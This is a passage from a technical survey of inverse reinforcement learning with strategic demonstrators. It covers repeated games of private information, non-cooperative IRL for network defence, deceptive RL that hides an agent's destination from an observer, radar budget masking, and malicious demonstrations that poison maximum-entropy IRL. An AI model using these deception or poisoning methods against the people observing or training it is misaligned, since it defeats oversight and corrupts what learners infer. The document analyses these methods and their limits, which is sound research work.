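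The proof is valid, but it assumes that the pragmatic learner plays its best response to the actual teachers, and the learner responds only to a model of them. When simulated people followed that model exactly, the pragmatic learner did better than the literal one, as expected. So the people in the showing group must have differed from the model in a way that hurt the pragmatic learner more.

Milli and Dragan first suspected that people vary. When they fitted both models to each participant, the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the doing group, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the showing group. The other 30% were told to teach but behaved more like people doing the task. In a simulation where only 70% of the teachers followed the pedagogic model, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly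 changed.

They also tried a model in which each person mixes the two ways of acting, taking a pedagogic step with probability q. A value of 0.5 fitted the showing group best. The pragmatic learner was still right 97% of the time when every simulated person had q = 0.5. Its accuracy fell to 90% when the simulated people had the values of q estimated for each participant, which tended to form two clusters. This suggests that the differences between people reduce accuracy more than the mixing does.

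Still, at 90% the pragmatic learner would have beaten the literal one, so variation explains only part of the result. Milli and Dragan attribute the rest to other departures from the model that they couldn't identify. People in Ho and colleagues' first experiment also swerved in a way the researchers' model hadn't predicted, so real teaching may well have more such quirks.

### Better predictions and worse inferences

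To improve the pragmatic learner, Milli and Dragan gave it the mixed model of people. This model predicted the demonstrations far better than either pure model, but the learner became no more accurate. Their second explanation is that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring rewards.

The proof is a small numerical example that can be restated with cyclists. Suppose there is a third road, a towpath, and a city has records of nine rides by cyclists whose types it knows. Hurried cyclists took the main road twice and the towpath once. Quiet cyclists took the towpath twice and the lane four times. Two models match for hurried cyclists but differ for quiet ones.

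| Model | Hurried: main road | Hurried: towpath | Quiet: towpath | Quiet: lane |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model A matches the records exactly and makes them four times as probable as model B does. A learner then uses each model to infer the types, starting from a probability of 0.5 for each. With either model, the main road means "hurry" and the lane means "quiet", so only the three towpath rides are in doubt. Model A gives each type 1/2 for those rides, so the probability it assigns to the three true types is (1/2)³ = 0.125. Model B gives "quiet" 2/3, which makes the probability (1/3)(2/3)² = 0.148, so it infers the types better even though it predicts the records worse. (Milli and Dragan print the last exponent as 3, which would give 0.099 and reverse the result.)

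This example depends on a mistaken prior. The learner starts with a probability of one half for "quiet", but quiet cyclists made six of the nine rides. If it started from 2/3, model A would score 0.148 and model B 0.128, so the better predictor would also be better at inference. A wrong prior probably doesn't explain the result of the tile experiment, where participants demonstrated all eight reward functions.

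A model can predict better than another and still infer worse, even when the prior is correct. Suppose one model is badly wrong about which side of the towpath people ride on, but equally wrong for both types. It predicts poorly, but the error cancels in Bayes' rule and doesn't affect the inference. A second model that is right about the side but slightly wrong about which type prefers the towpath may predict better but infer the rider's type less accurately.

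Someone choosing between models of a demonstrator should therefore compare the accuracy of the inferences each produces, as well as how well each fits the behaviour. This requires some demonstrations whose true θ is known, for instance because the experimenter assigned it. Milli and Dragan note that one could fit a model directly for accurate inference, but that this is much harder to compute because every update involves a sum over all possible rewards.

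### How far the results reach

The tile experiment is a mild test of the effect of a wrong behavioural model, because the grid is small and the learner only has to pick the right reward from eight candidates. With continuous rewards, a wrong model can cause far larger errors, as in Skalse and Abate's worst-case results. Those results concern literal demonstrators. Modelling a strategic demonstrator requires further assumptions that can be wrong, such as the level of reasoning, the value of α and the demonstrator's beliefs about the learner. These additional sources of error are a reason to solve the game under several plausible models and check whether the learner's decision changes.

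Milli and Dragan's ranking also depends on shared payoffs. The first and third lines of the proof hold for the learner's own payoff in any game, because they follow from the definition of a best response. The second line holds only if the learner also gains when the demonstrator improves their own payoff. This fails at the toll booth, where a cyclist who gains by taking the wrong road makes the city worse off. Literal inference can therefore be the worst assumption when the demonstrator might be misleading the learner, even though it may be the safer one when they might be teaching.

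## Solving the game when the demonstrator wants to mislead

A demonstrator who profits from the learner's mistakes must still act on their real goals at some point, and the learner can see those actions. Using private information therefore tends to reveal it, and it then loses its value.

Suppose that every day a hacker attacks either a company's payroll server or the computer that runs its plant. Half of all hackers are thieves, who care only about the payroll server, and half are saboteurs, who care only about the plant computer. The company can guard only one computer a day. If the hacker attacks the computer they care about while the company is guarding the other one, the hacker gains 1 and the company loses 1. The company can see which computer the hacker attacked, but not what the hacker gained.

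| Hacker's type and action | Company guards the plant | Company guards payroll |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thief attacks payroll | 1 | 0 |
| Thief attacks the plant | 0 | 0 |
| Saboteur attacks payroll | 0 | 0 |
| Saboteur attacks the plant | 0 | 1 |

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who developed the theory of such repeated games in the 1960s, used this pair of payoff tables. A hacker who attacks their preferred computer on the first day gains 1/2 on average, because the company can only guess which one to guard. The attack reveals the hacker's type, so the company guards the right computer from then on and the hacker gains nothing more. A hacker who ignores their own preference and tosses a coin every day gains 1/4 a day, averaged over the two types, whichever computer the company guards. Over 100 days, this hacker gains 25, compared with 1/2 for the hacker who uses the information at once.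 The hacker can do slightly better by tossing the coin for 99 days and attacking the preferred computer on the last day, when the company can no longer use what it learns.

Reversing the sign of the payoffs reverses the conclusion. Suppose a lorry driver has a permit for either the main road or the lane, but not both, and an inspector watches one of the two roads each day. The driver loses 1 each time the inspector catches them on the road without a permit. A driver who tosses a coin to choose the road hides which permit is missing, but loses 1/4 a day on average. A driver who always takes the permitted road reveals which permit is missing on the first day, but never loses anything because the inspector can't use the information.

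### How much to reveal

The same rule applies to both cases. Let p be the learner's probability for one of the two types, and let u(p) be the average payoff per round the demonstrator can guarantee by behaving the same way whatever their type. Then u(p) = p(1 − p) for the hacker, which is 1/4 at p = 1/2, and u(p) = −p(1 − p) for the lorry driver.

A demonstrator can also make their first move depend partly on their type and then reveal nothing more. This splits the learner's belief p into several possible posteriors that average to p, and the demonstrator earns the average of u at those posteriors. The best average they can reach this way is the value at p of the smallest concave function that lies on or above u. The hacker's u is concave and peaks at 1/2, so splitting the belief only lowers the payoff. The driver's u is 0 at both ends and negative in between, so the smallest concave function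 above it is the constant 0, which the driver reaches by revealing everything.

No strategy beats this by more than an amount per round that shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. Each time the demonstrator exploits their type, they shift the learner's belief about it, and that belief can move only a limited amount before it settles.

Sometimes the best plan is to reveal part of the truth. Suppose the company can now prepare for theft, for sabotage, or for both. The hacker gains 4 if the company prepares only for the wrong type, and nothing if it prepares only for the right one. If it prepares for both, the hacker gains 2 by attacking the computer they care about and loses 2 by attacking the other one.

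A hacker gains nothing after the first day by always attacking the preferred computer, because the company prepares for the right type, and gains nothing by tossing a fair coin, because the company prepares for both. Suppose instead that the hacker makes one random choice at the start, attacking the preferred computer every day with probability 3/4 and the other one every day with probability 1/4. When the company sees attacks on payroll, it believes with probability 3/4 that it faces a thief. Its expected daily loss is then 1/4 × 4 = 1 if it prepares for theft, 3/4 × 2 − 1/4 × 2 = 1 if it prepares for both, and 3 if it prepares for sabotage. The hacker therefore gains 1 a day by being honest with probability 3/4. This is semi-separating behaviour, and an analyst who considers only honest and completely uninformative demonstrations would miss it.

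### Non-cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues extend this kind of analysis to tasks whose state changes as the players act. Their model, non-cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (N-CIRL), has the same components as the cooperative game, except that the attacker receives R(s, a, d, s′; θ) and the defender receives −R(s, a, d, s′; θ), where a is the attacker's action and d is the defender's. At every stage both players see the state and then act simultaneously. The cooperative game could be solved by having a coordinator choose for both players, but that doesn't work here because the players have opposite goals.

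Let b be the defender's belief about θ. After the attacker acts, Bayes' rule turns b into b′, with the attacker's strategy π_A as the likelihood. The defender's own action and the next state do not affect this update, because neither depends on θ once the attacker has acted. The value of the game to the attacker then satisfies

v(s, b) = max over π_A, min over π_D of { E[R(s, a, d, s′; θ)] + γ E[v(s′, b′)] }

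This turns a long game into a series of one-stage games whose payoffs include both the immediate reward and the value of the belief that the action produces.

The hacker's original game, limited to two days with no discounting, shows how the equation works. On the last day the hacker has no reason to hide and attacks the preferred computer. If the company believes with probability p that it faces a thief, it guards the likelier target, and the hacker gains the smaller of p and 1 − p on average. On the first day, suppose each type attacks its preferred computer with probability q, where q is at least 1/2. The hacker gains q/2 that day. The company's belief in the type that the attack suggests rises to q, so the last day is worth only 1 − q. The total is

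q/2 + (1 − q) = 1 − q/2

which is highest at q = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. The hacker should toss a coin on the first day and attack the preferred computer on the second.

Zhang and colleagues prove that applying the equation repeatedly converges to the true value from any starting guess. The process also yields the attacker's equilibrium strategy, but not the defender's.

### Why the defender needs a second equation

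To use the equation during play, the defender has to update b, which requires knowing the attacker's strategy, and the defender can't see that strategy. The defender could compute the equilibrium strategy and assume the attacker follows it, but this assumption is not safe.

In the equilibrium of the two-day game, the hacker picks the first computer to attack at random, with equal probability. A company that assumes this learns nothing from the first attack, so its belief stays at 1/2 and it finds guarding either computer on the second day equally good. If it guards a random computer each day, a thief who attacks payroll both days gains 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, which is more than 3/4. If the company instead assumes that the first attack reveals the hacker's target and guards that computer on the second day, the thief can attack the plant first, gain nothing, and then gain 1 from the unguarded payroll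 server.

The company should guard a random computer on the first day and then, with probability 3/4, guard whichever one the hacker attacked. A thief who attacks payroll twice gains 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 on average, and one who attacks the plant first gains 0 + 3/4. The same is true for saboteurs with the computers swapped, so no hacker can average more than 3/4. No other plan keeps the gain this low, but based on its belief alone, the company has no reason to choose 3/4 over any other probability.

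Zhang and colleagues find the defender's strategy by means of a dual game, an auxiliary game that De Meyer and Rosenberg had developed in the 1990s. In the dual game, the attacker chooses their own type θ and receives a bonus ζ(θ) for it on top of the usual reward. The defender knows the list of bonuses and needs no belief about the type. Its value satisfies

w(s, ζ) = min over π_D and ξ, max over θ and a of { ζ(θ) + E[R(s, a, d, s′; θ)] + γ E[w(s′, ξ) − ξ(θ)] }

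At each stage, the defender chooses how to act and chooses ξ, which contains a new list of bonuses for each combination of attack and next state it might observe. It then carries forward the list for the combination it observes. This list serves the same purpose as the updated belief, but the defender can compute it from the attacker's action alone.

In the two-day game, −ζ(θ) can be read as the total the company will let type θ gain from now on. The company starts with 3/4 for each type. If the hacker attacks payroll on the first day, a thief would have gained 1/2 on average, so the company will let a thief gain only another 1/4. A saboteur would have gained nothing and can still gain 3/4. Guarding payroll with probability 3/4 on the second day gives each type exactly these amounts. Zhang and colleagues rely on Rosenberg's result that an equilibrium strategy for the defender in the dual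 game is also one in the original game, provided the defender starts from the right list for its prior. In this example, that list follows from the symmetry between the types.

### Approximating both strategies

Beliefs and lists of bonuses vary continuously, so a computer can't solve either equation at every point. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, non-cooperative point-based value iteration, stores values for a finite set of points and interpolates between them. It repeatedly updates the stored values, then adds new points that the players could reach from the existing ones. For the attacker, it adds the reachable belief that differs most from the current one.

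Each update solves a linear programme, a problem of maximising or minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, for which fast solvers exist. For the attacker, the programme maximises a number V, subject to the condition that V is no higher than what the attacker would earn against each possible action of the defender. These conditions replace the minimum in the equation. The unknowns are the joint probabilities of types and actions, which keep everything linear. On the last day of the hacker's game, let x be the probability that the hacker is a thief and attacks payroll, and let y be the probability that the hacker is a saboteur and attacks the plant. The programme is then

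maximise V, subject to V ≤ x, V ≤ y, x ≤ 1/2 and y ≤ 1/2

which gives V = 1/2, as before. A second programme with minimum and maximum exchanged finds the defender's strategy in the dual game.

The interpolation relies on v being concave in the belief. In an ordinary POMDP the value is convex because a decision-maker does better with more information. Here v is the attacker's payoff, and the attacker does no better on average when the defender learns more about θ. Interpolating between points on a concave function never overestimates it, so the algorithm gets a lower bound on v. The dual value w is convex, which gives an upper bound in the same way.

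### How much a learning defender gains

Zhang and colleagues first compare N-CIRL with learning from old records in a small example. In each of two rounds, a burglar visits either a museum or a gallery, and a guard protects one of them. The museum is worth θ to the burglar and the gallery 1 − θ, but a guarded building is worth half as much. The burglar's true θ is 2/3. A guard who relies on old records that suggest θ = 1/3 protects the gallery both times, so the burglar takes 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3 from the museum. A guard who instead tosses a coin in the first round loses 1/2 on average. After seeing the burglar at the museum, this guard protects it in the second round and loses 1/3, for a total of 5/6.

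However, this calculation assumes that the burglar doesn't try to mislead the guard. If the burglar starts with the gallery, they gain only 1/4 on average, but the guard then protects the gallery and leaves the museum open, which is worth 2/3. The total is 11/12, more than 5/6, so the strategies in the example are not an equilibrium. N-CIRL still does better than relying on the old records, but most of that advantage doesn't come from learning. A guard who tosses a coin in both rounds and learns nothing would concede 1 on average. Dropping the outdated records therefore reduces the burglar's gain by 1/3, and learning reduces it by at most another 1/6.

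The main experiment simulates attacks on computer networks. Each network is an attack graph, in which a node stands for a condition, such as access to a certain machine, and an edge stands for an exploit that leads from one condition to another. At each stage the attacker tries some exploits and the defender blocks some. Unblocked exploits succeed with probability 0.8. The attacker earns rewards for reaching new nodes, and the size of these rewards depends on which of ten possible intents the attacker has. Both sides' actions reduce their own payoffs. The experiment used 20 random graphs for each size from 6 to 10 nodes, and each game had as many stages as its graph had nodes. The largest of these had only 64 states, though each player had 676 possible actions.

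Zhang and colleagues compared the N-CIRL defender with one trained by multi-agent IRL, which infers an intent from past equilibrium play and then plays the equilibrium strategy for that intent. The current attacker's intent usually differed from the inferred one. Attackers earned less on average against the N-CIRL defender. This wasn't obvious in advance, because a defender that learns during the attack also gives the attacker a chance to deceive it. Zhang and colleagues believe that the attacker eventually has to stop deceiving and pursue its real aim, which reveals that aim. They quote Rosenberg and Vieille's statement that the informed player "cannot exploit its private information without revealing it, at least to some extent".

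That explanation fits the theory, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. As with the guard, the defender trained on old attacks loses partly because it assigns high probability to the wrong intent. Adding a defender that is given the ten possible intents but never updates its belief would show how much of the gain comes from learning.

### Hiding from a learner that suspects nothing

Many learners don't allow for deception. Rucker, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification*, applied IRL to 36 simulated battles in which one side had orders to assault, outflank or fall back. They wanted to identify an opponent's strategy from the recovered rewards, for example to set a trap for an aggressive opponent. The players in the simulation had no reason to disguise their strategy, but a real opponent who expected the trap would have reason to.

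Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider such a disguise. In their main example, a radar tracks a hostile target. The target sends out interference, which determines how well each possible radar signal would work, then observes which signal the radar chooses and tries to infer the radar's limits. These limits are a budget constraint, whereas IRL usually infers a reward, but the radar still has to act effectively without letting the observer work out why it acted as it did.

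The target's method comes from the economics of revealed preference, which studies whether someone's choices are consistent with maximising a utility function. Suppose apples cost 1 and loaves cost 2 one week, and a shopper spends 10 on two apples and four loaves. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper spends 10 on four apples and two loaves. Each week, the other week's basket would have cost only 8. If the shopper likes having more of everything, each purchase shows that they prefer the basket they bought that week to the other one, so no fixed preference explains both. Afriat's theorem (1967) provides a complete test for consistency, in the form of a set of linear inequalities that has a solution exactly when some utility function makes every purchase optimal.

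Pattanayak and colleagues adapt the test to a known utility and an unknown budget. Let u_k be the utility that the target's k-th probe creates, x_k the radar's response, and g(x) the amount of the radar's budget that a response x uses. The true budget has to satisfy

g(x_j) − g(x_k) − λ_k [u_k(x_j) − u_k(x_k)] ≥ 0

for every pair of probes j and k. The positive number λ_k converts utility into budget units. If response x_j would have worked better than x_k against probe k, it must have been more expensive, or the radar would have chosen it. The margin is the smallest value of the left-hand side over all pairs of different probes. Pattanayak and colleagues treat it as a measure of how confident the target can be in its estimate.

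To hide its budget, the radar behaves as if its limits were slightly different from the real ones. It chooses the smallest change, measured by the sum of squares, that reduces the margin to at most 1 − η times its original value. It changes nothing when η = 0, and the margin must fall to zero or below when η = 1.

Suppose a radar has one unit of power to divide between two channels. Against one probe, its utility is 0.75 ln(power in channel 1) + 0.25 ln(power in channel 2), and against another the weights are swapped. It responds with (0.75, 0.25) and then (0.25, 0.75). Against either probe, the response to the other would have given 0.549 less utility, and this difference is the margin. One way to halve the margin is to act as if only half a unit of power were available. But the radar still divides its power three to one, and a target that knows the utility can tell from this ratio that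 the power limit weights both channels equally. The radar has hidden how much power it has but not how the limit weights each channel. A smaller margin therefore protects the radar less than it seems to, at least against a target that looks at more than the margin.

In the simulation, the radar responded to 100 probes with six-component signals, and η ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. Stronger masking required larger departures from the budget, as the method implies. Pattanayak and colleagues say that small violations cause large losses for the target, but they measure those losses by η, the reduction in the margin that the radar set out to achieve, rather than by the error in the target's reconstruction of the budget.

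### Hiding a destination

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, measure what an observer concludes. The agent knows its true reward function, and the observer has a list of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. In most of their tests, each candidate represents a possible destination on a map. For each destination, the observer adds up how much value each of the agent's steps loses compared with the best step towards it, and gives destinations with smaller losses a higher probability.

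They propose two methods for deceiving this observer that need only the Q-values for each candidate destination. In the ambiguity method, the agent considers only steps that bring it closer to its real destination and picks the one that leaves the observer most uncertain. Once the agent would have to move away from a false destination, it ignores that destination, because trying to keep them all plausible makes it zigzag. In the irrationality method, the agent picks steps using a weighted sum of each step's value and how little sense the path so far makes for any destination.

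The tests used 40 path-planning maps and ten Pac-Man maps, with an observer that didn't expect deception. The score was the highest probability the observer gave to any false destination minus the probability it gave to the true one, averaged over the journey. The honest agent scored −0.24, the ambiguity method −0.16, and the irrationality method −0.13 with a low weight on irrationality and −0.009 with a high one. A negative score means that the observer still gave the true destination a higher probability on average, so even the most deceptive agent only made a false destination look about as likely as the true one. Some of that agent's paths were more than four times as long as the honest one. The ambiguity method had the shortest paths of the deceptive methods.

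All the agents' goals became easier to infer over time, because an agent that earns its reward at a destination eventually has to go there. Unlike the hacker, who could collect the reward on the last day without consequences, a traveller reveals more about its goal with each of the last few steps.

Liu and colleagues then showed partial paths to 69 people and warned them that the agent might be hiding its destination. After seeing a quarter of the path, people did little better than chance at identifying the destination, and the deceptive paths generally misled them for longer than they had misled the algorithm. But people were also worse than the algorithm at reading honest paths, and early on they rated false destinations above the true one even for the honest agent. Liu and colleagues suspect that the participants were looking for a trick. If so, a warning can make honest behaviour harder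 to interpret, although some of the errors may reflect how hard it is to judge the shortest route by eye. Participants were also paid a flat US$4, so they had little reason to think hard.

### Demonstrations meant to do harm

A demonstrator with nothing to hide may still want the learner to fail. This can happen when a learner collects demonstrations from unvetted people. *Generating Malicious Demonstration Policies to Exploit Vulnerabilities in IRL* (Alipanah and Pant, 2025) studies how an attacker could design demonstrations for this purpose, and *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations* (Alipanah, 2025) develops the work at length.

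The learner runs maximum-entropy IRL on a mixture of demonstrations. A fraction δ comes from the attacker and the rest from a genuine expert. To avoid detection, the attacker has to keep their average feature totals within a distance ε of the expert's. The learner matches the feature totals of the mixture, so if the true reward is linear in the features, the value of what it learns is

(1 − δ) × (value of the expert's behaviour) + δ × (value of the attacker's behaviour)

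The attacker can't change the first term, so they do the most damage by behaving as badly as possible within the limit ε. They don't need to work out how the algorithm will respond. Alipanah shows how to find the worst behaviour within the limit by solving a convex optimisation problem. The formula also implies that the learner loses at most δε times the length of the true reward vector, because the two values can differ by at most ε times that length.

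The experiments tested this in two gridworlds, with 1,000 demonstrations each. In CliffWorld, the learner has ten steps to reach a goal next to a cliff, and every step into the cliff carries a penalty of 10. Making 10% of the demonstrations malicious did about as much damage there as making 50% random, even though the random ones had to stay within the same limit ε. *Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities* (2025), a poster by Alipanah and Pant on the same attack, reports that average return fell by about 10 units when 10% of the demonstrations were malicious.

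By the formula, a loss of 10 from a tenth of the data means that the malicious demonstrations were worth about 100 units less than the expert's. Someone would have to spend most of a ten-step trip in the cliff to do that badly, which anyone who looked at the demonstration would notice. The poster also reports that when the attacker must stay close to the expert's feature totals, the damage is limited even if they supply a large share of the data. The attack is therefore most dangerous when nobody checks the data, or when a small difference in the features makes a large difference to the reward.

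In the other gridworld, Four Rooms, the learner's performance held up unless both δ and ε were high. Alipanah attributes this to the larger map, longer trips and milder penalties, but all three changed at once, so the experiment can't show which of them matters. Alipanah also tried to detect the attack with a neural network that compresses each trajectory into a few numbers, so that unusual ones stand out. The malicious trajectories were harder to tell apart from the expert's in CliffWorld, where they do more harm, than in Four Rooms. In all these tests, the attacker knew the true reward and the expert's feature totals, which a real attacker would have to estimate.

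### Why masking a fixed learner is not an equilibrium

In each of these studies of masking and sabotage, the learner uses the same method whatever the demonstrator does. The demonstrator's behaviour is at most a best response to that method. An equilibrium would also require the method to be a best response to the demonstrator's behaviour, and it usually isn't.

As in the toll game, a learner that expects a trick can change its rule. If the company knew that the hacker would attack the wrong computer first, it would guard the other one on the second day, and the hacker would gain nothing from the trick.

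An observer who knows how a disguise works can often undo it. A target that knows the radar acts as if it had half its real power can double its estimate of that power. Someone who knows Liu and colleagues' ambiguity method can compute the path it would produce for each possible destination, and rule out a destination as soon as the agent leaves the path for that destination. This may identify the destination earlier than the observer in their tests did. To resist such an observer, the agent would have to randomise, as the hacker does, so that several destinations could have produced the same path.

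The researchers recognise this limit. Pattanayak and colleagues leave to later work the game in which the target knows about the masking. Liu and colleagues point out that planning against a model of the observer is optimal only if the real observer reasons the same way, which they consider unlikely. Their two methods avoid committing to such a model but guarantee nothing against an observer who adapts.

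Results for a fixed learner are still useful when the learner is in fact fixed, for example because it runs on equipment that its owner rarely updates. They show how much the learner can lose with its current rule. In a zero-sum game, the analyst can subtract the equilibrium value from that loss to find how much of it a better rule would prevent. The company loses up to 1 by trusting the first attack and at most 3/4 by guarding the attacked computer with probability 3/4, so changing the rule is worth up to 1/4. The company can rely on the 3/4 limit without knowing the hacker's strategy, but only because the hacker's gain equals the company's loss. That is no longer true when their interests only partly conflict.

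## Solving the game when interests partly conflict

The company and the hacker wanted exactly opposite things, but most demonstrators agree with the learner about something. Suppose a worker shows a machine how to do a job. The machine infers from the demonstration whether the worker is fast or slow, and then sets a high or a low quota for the coming weeks. The demonstration itself is worth this much to the worker:

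| | Works fast | Works slowly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast worker | 3 | 2 |
| Slow worker | 0 | 2 |

Both types of worker value a low quota g = 2 more than a high one. The machine's payoff is 1 if the quota matches the worker's type (high for fast, low for slow) and 0 otherwise. Both sides know that 60% of workers are fast, and the machine can't commit to a rule in advance. Slow workers want to reveal their type, while fast workers want to pass for slow ones.

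### Finding the equilibrium

A slow worker gives up 2 by working fast. They could gain at most 2 in return, and only if the machine always gave the low quota after fast work and the high quota after slow work. But then all fast workers would work fast too, making up at least 60% of those who did, and the machine would do better to give the high quota after fast work. So slow workers always work slowly, and anyone who works fast reveals that they are a fast worker and gets the high quota.

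If fast workers always worked fast, slow work would prove that a worker was slow, and the machine would answer it with the low quota. A fast worker could then earn 2 + 2 = 4 by working slowly, instead of 3. If fast workers always worked slowly, the machine would learn nothing and give everyone the high quota, since most workers are fast. A fast worker would then earn 2, and could get at least 3 by working fast. In equilibrium they must therefore do each some of the time, which makes sense only if both pay the same. Write y for the probability that the machine answers slow work with the low quota:

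3 = 2 + 2y, so y = 1/2

The machine will mix like this only if a person who works slowly is equally likely to be fast or slow. If fast workers hide with probability h, that means

0.6h = 0.4, so h = 2/3

Every other combination fails, so this is the only equilibrium. Nobody has to choose at random, since two thirds of the fast workers could always hide while the rest never do.

| Situation | Share of correct quotas | Fast worker earns | Slow worker earns |
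| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers are literal and the machine trusts them | 1.0 | 3 | 4 |
| The machine trusts them and fast workers exploit it | 0.4 | 4 | 4 |
| Equilibrium | 0.6 | 3 | 3 |
| The machine ignores the demonstration and sets high quotas | 0.6 | 3 | 2 |

In equilibrium, the machine does no better than if it had never watched the workers. It sets the high quota after fast work, and after slow work the two quotas are equally good choices, so it could always set the high quota without losing anything. Fast workers also gain nothing from being able to hide their speed. Slow workers are worse off because slow work is no longer reliable evidence that a worker is slow, but they would do even worse if the machine stopped watching.

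The company's equilibrium strategy limited its losses whatever the hacker did, but the machine's equilibrium strategy doesn't protect it in this way. If every fast worker hid their speed and the machine kept tossing a coin to set the quota after slow work, it would be right only half the time. Setting high quotas for everyone guarantees that it is right 60% of the time. A designer who isn't sure that workers will play the equilibrium should therefore prefer that simpler rule here.

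### When hiding pays

For other values of g, a fast worker is indifferent when 3 = 2 + gy, so y = 1/g. As g rises, the machine answers slow work with the low quota less often, and with g = 4 it does so only a quarter of the time. But h doesn't depend on g, so two thirds of fast workers still hide.

If g is below 1, no one hides. Even if hiding guaranteed a low quota, a fast worker would get only 2 + g, which is less than 3, so everyone is literal and the machine is always right. If the demonstration takes one week and a low quota is worth 1 for each week it lasts, the demonstration weight is α = 1/(1 + g), and hiding begins when α drops below 1/2.

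The equilibrium also depends on the mix of workers. Suppose only 40% are fast. Even if all of them hide by working slowly, a person who works slowly is probably slow, so the machine sets the low quota. If the machine responds to fast work with the high quota, a fast worker gets 2 + g by hiding and 3 by working fast. So whenever g exceeds 1, there is a pooling equilibrium in which everyone works slowly, and the machine is right about the 60% who are slow.

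*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) introduced the theory of such costly signals to explain why employers would pay more for education even if it taught nothing useful. The explanation requires education to cost able people less. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would respond to the wage offer in the same way, and employers could learn nothing about ability from education.

In Spence's example, one group produces 1 and the other 2, and y units of education cost the first group y and the second y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y\* units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive group gets no education if 2 − y\* is less than 1, and the more productive group gets y\* units if 2 − y\*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold for any y\* between 1 and 2, so there are infinitely many equilibria, some worse than others. At y\* = 1.5, the more productive group keeps 1.25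 after paying for education, and the other group earns 1. If the groups are the same size, both would do better if nobody signaled, because everyone would then earn 1.5.

In the quota game, working slowly is the signal that earns the prize. A fast worker loses 1 by working slowly and a slow worker loses nothing. Spence's model requires this kind of difference, but a loss of 1 is too small to stop fast workers from imitating slow ones for a prize of 2. Just as Spence's employer can ask for more education, the machine's designer can make the demonstration longer. Over three days, a fast worker would lose 3 by hiding and gain only 2, so fast workers would work fast and a worker's pace would reveal their type. Unlike Spence's productive group, slow workers would lose nothing by signaling, because working slowly suits them anyway.

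Spence describes equilibrium as a loop in which the employer's beliefs determine wages, wages determine who gets educated, and the productivity of the people hired confirms the beliefs. If owners retrain a machine on each batch of workers, it follows the same loop but may not reach equilibrium. Like the city with the toll booth, it can alternate between taking workers' behavior at face value and discounting it, while fast workers stop and start hiding their speed in response.

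### Acting a part, seen through a blurred lens

A follower who poses as another type has to act against their own preferences for as long as the learner watches. Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* that earlier work on deceptive followers, including that of Birmpas and colleagues, leaves this out by letting followers report a false profile. In one of their examples, a government pays travellers to take public transport and offers more to those who seem to prefer driving. Someone who likes the train can pose as someone who prefers driving, but only by driving more than they want to and getting no subsidy for those trips.

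Araldo and colleagues prove an upper limit on what an agent can gain this way. The limit is lower when the regulator finds the profiles harder to tell apart, so the regulator's uncertainty can help it by deterring manipulation. Their simulations with data on London travellers illustrate the effect.

Their regulator announces its rule in advance, but the quota game shows the same effect without an announcement. Suppose the machine misreads the worker's speed 26% of the time. Hiding then raises the chance of a low quota by at most 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48. This is worth 0.96 to a fast worker, who loses 1 by hiding, so fast workers work fast. The machine does best to follow what it sees, and it is right 74% of the time, compared with 60% when it sees perfectly. Fast workers earn 3.52 on average and slow workers 3.48, and both are better off than when the machine sees perfectly.

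The blur works only if the machine cannot get around it. If the machine could secretly check the recording, it would gain from doing so, and fast workers who suspected this would start to hide again. Too much blur also removes the benefit, since at an error rate of 40% the machine is again right only 60% of the time.

### Free messages stay vague

A worker could also tell the machine how fast they are. In the quota game this achieves nothing, because both types want the low quota and there is no penalty for lying, so both would say whatever gets it.

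Messages that don't directly affect payoffs can still convey information when different types want different responses. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a sender who privately knows a number and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. Suppose the worker's capacity θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The machine's ideal quota is θ, the worker's is θ − b, and each one's loss is the square of the distance between the actual quota and its ideal.

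With b = 0.1, a worker of capacity 0.7 would like a quota of 0.6. If the machine set the quota equal to the exact capacity reported, this worker would report 0.6. If the machine added 0.1 to correct for this, the worker would report 0.5, and each further correction would lead to a lower report. But a vague statement can be credible. Suppose the worker says only whether θ is below or above 0.7, and the machine sets the quota in the middle of that range, at 0.35 or 0.85. At θ = 0.7 the worker wants 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both quotas. Workers with lower capacity prefer 0.35 and those with higher capacity prefer 0.85, so they all tell the truth.

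Applying the same condition at every boundary shows that each range must be 4b narrower than the one below it. With b = 0.1, a third range would need a negative width, so two is the most the worker can convey. The limit changes with the conflict:

| Gap b between the quotas they want | Most ranges the worker can convey |
| --- | --- |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (nothing) |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 7 |

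Crawford and Sobel prove that under standard assumptions every equilibrium has this form. They also show, under further assumptions, that before the sender learns the private number both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most ranges, and that the receiver does better in it as the two sides' preferences become more similar. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and gives a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

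A demonstration can convey more than a free message because faking it takes effort. Suppose the same worker demonstrates at speed d and loses k(d − θ)² by departing from their natural pace. Away from the two ends of the range, there is an equilibrium in which everyone works about b/k below capacity and the machine adds b/k back. Working even slower would get a worker a slightly better quota, but the extra effort of pretending would cancel the gain. With b = 0.1 and k = 1, a worker of capacity 0.5 works at about 0.4 and gets a quota of 0.5. The machine infers the worker's capacity correctly, but the worker would still be worse off working at 0.5, because the machine would then infer a capacity of 0.6.

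This differs from hiding in the quota game, which makes the types impossible to tell apart. But a learner that treated these workers as literal demonstrators would set every quota too low.

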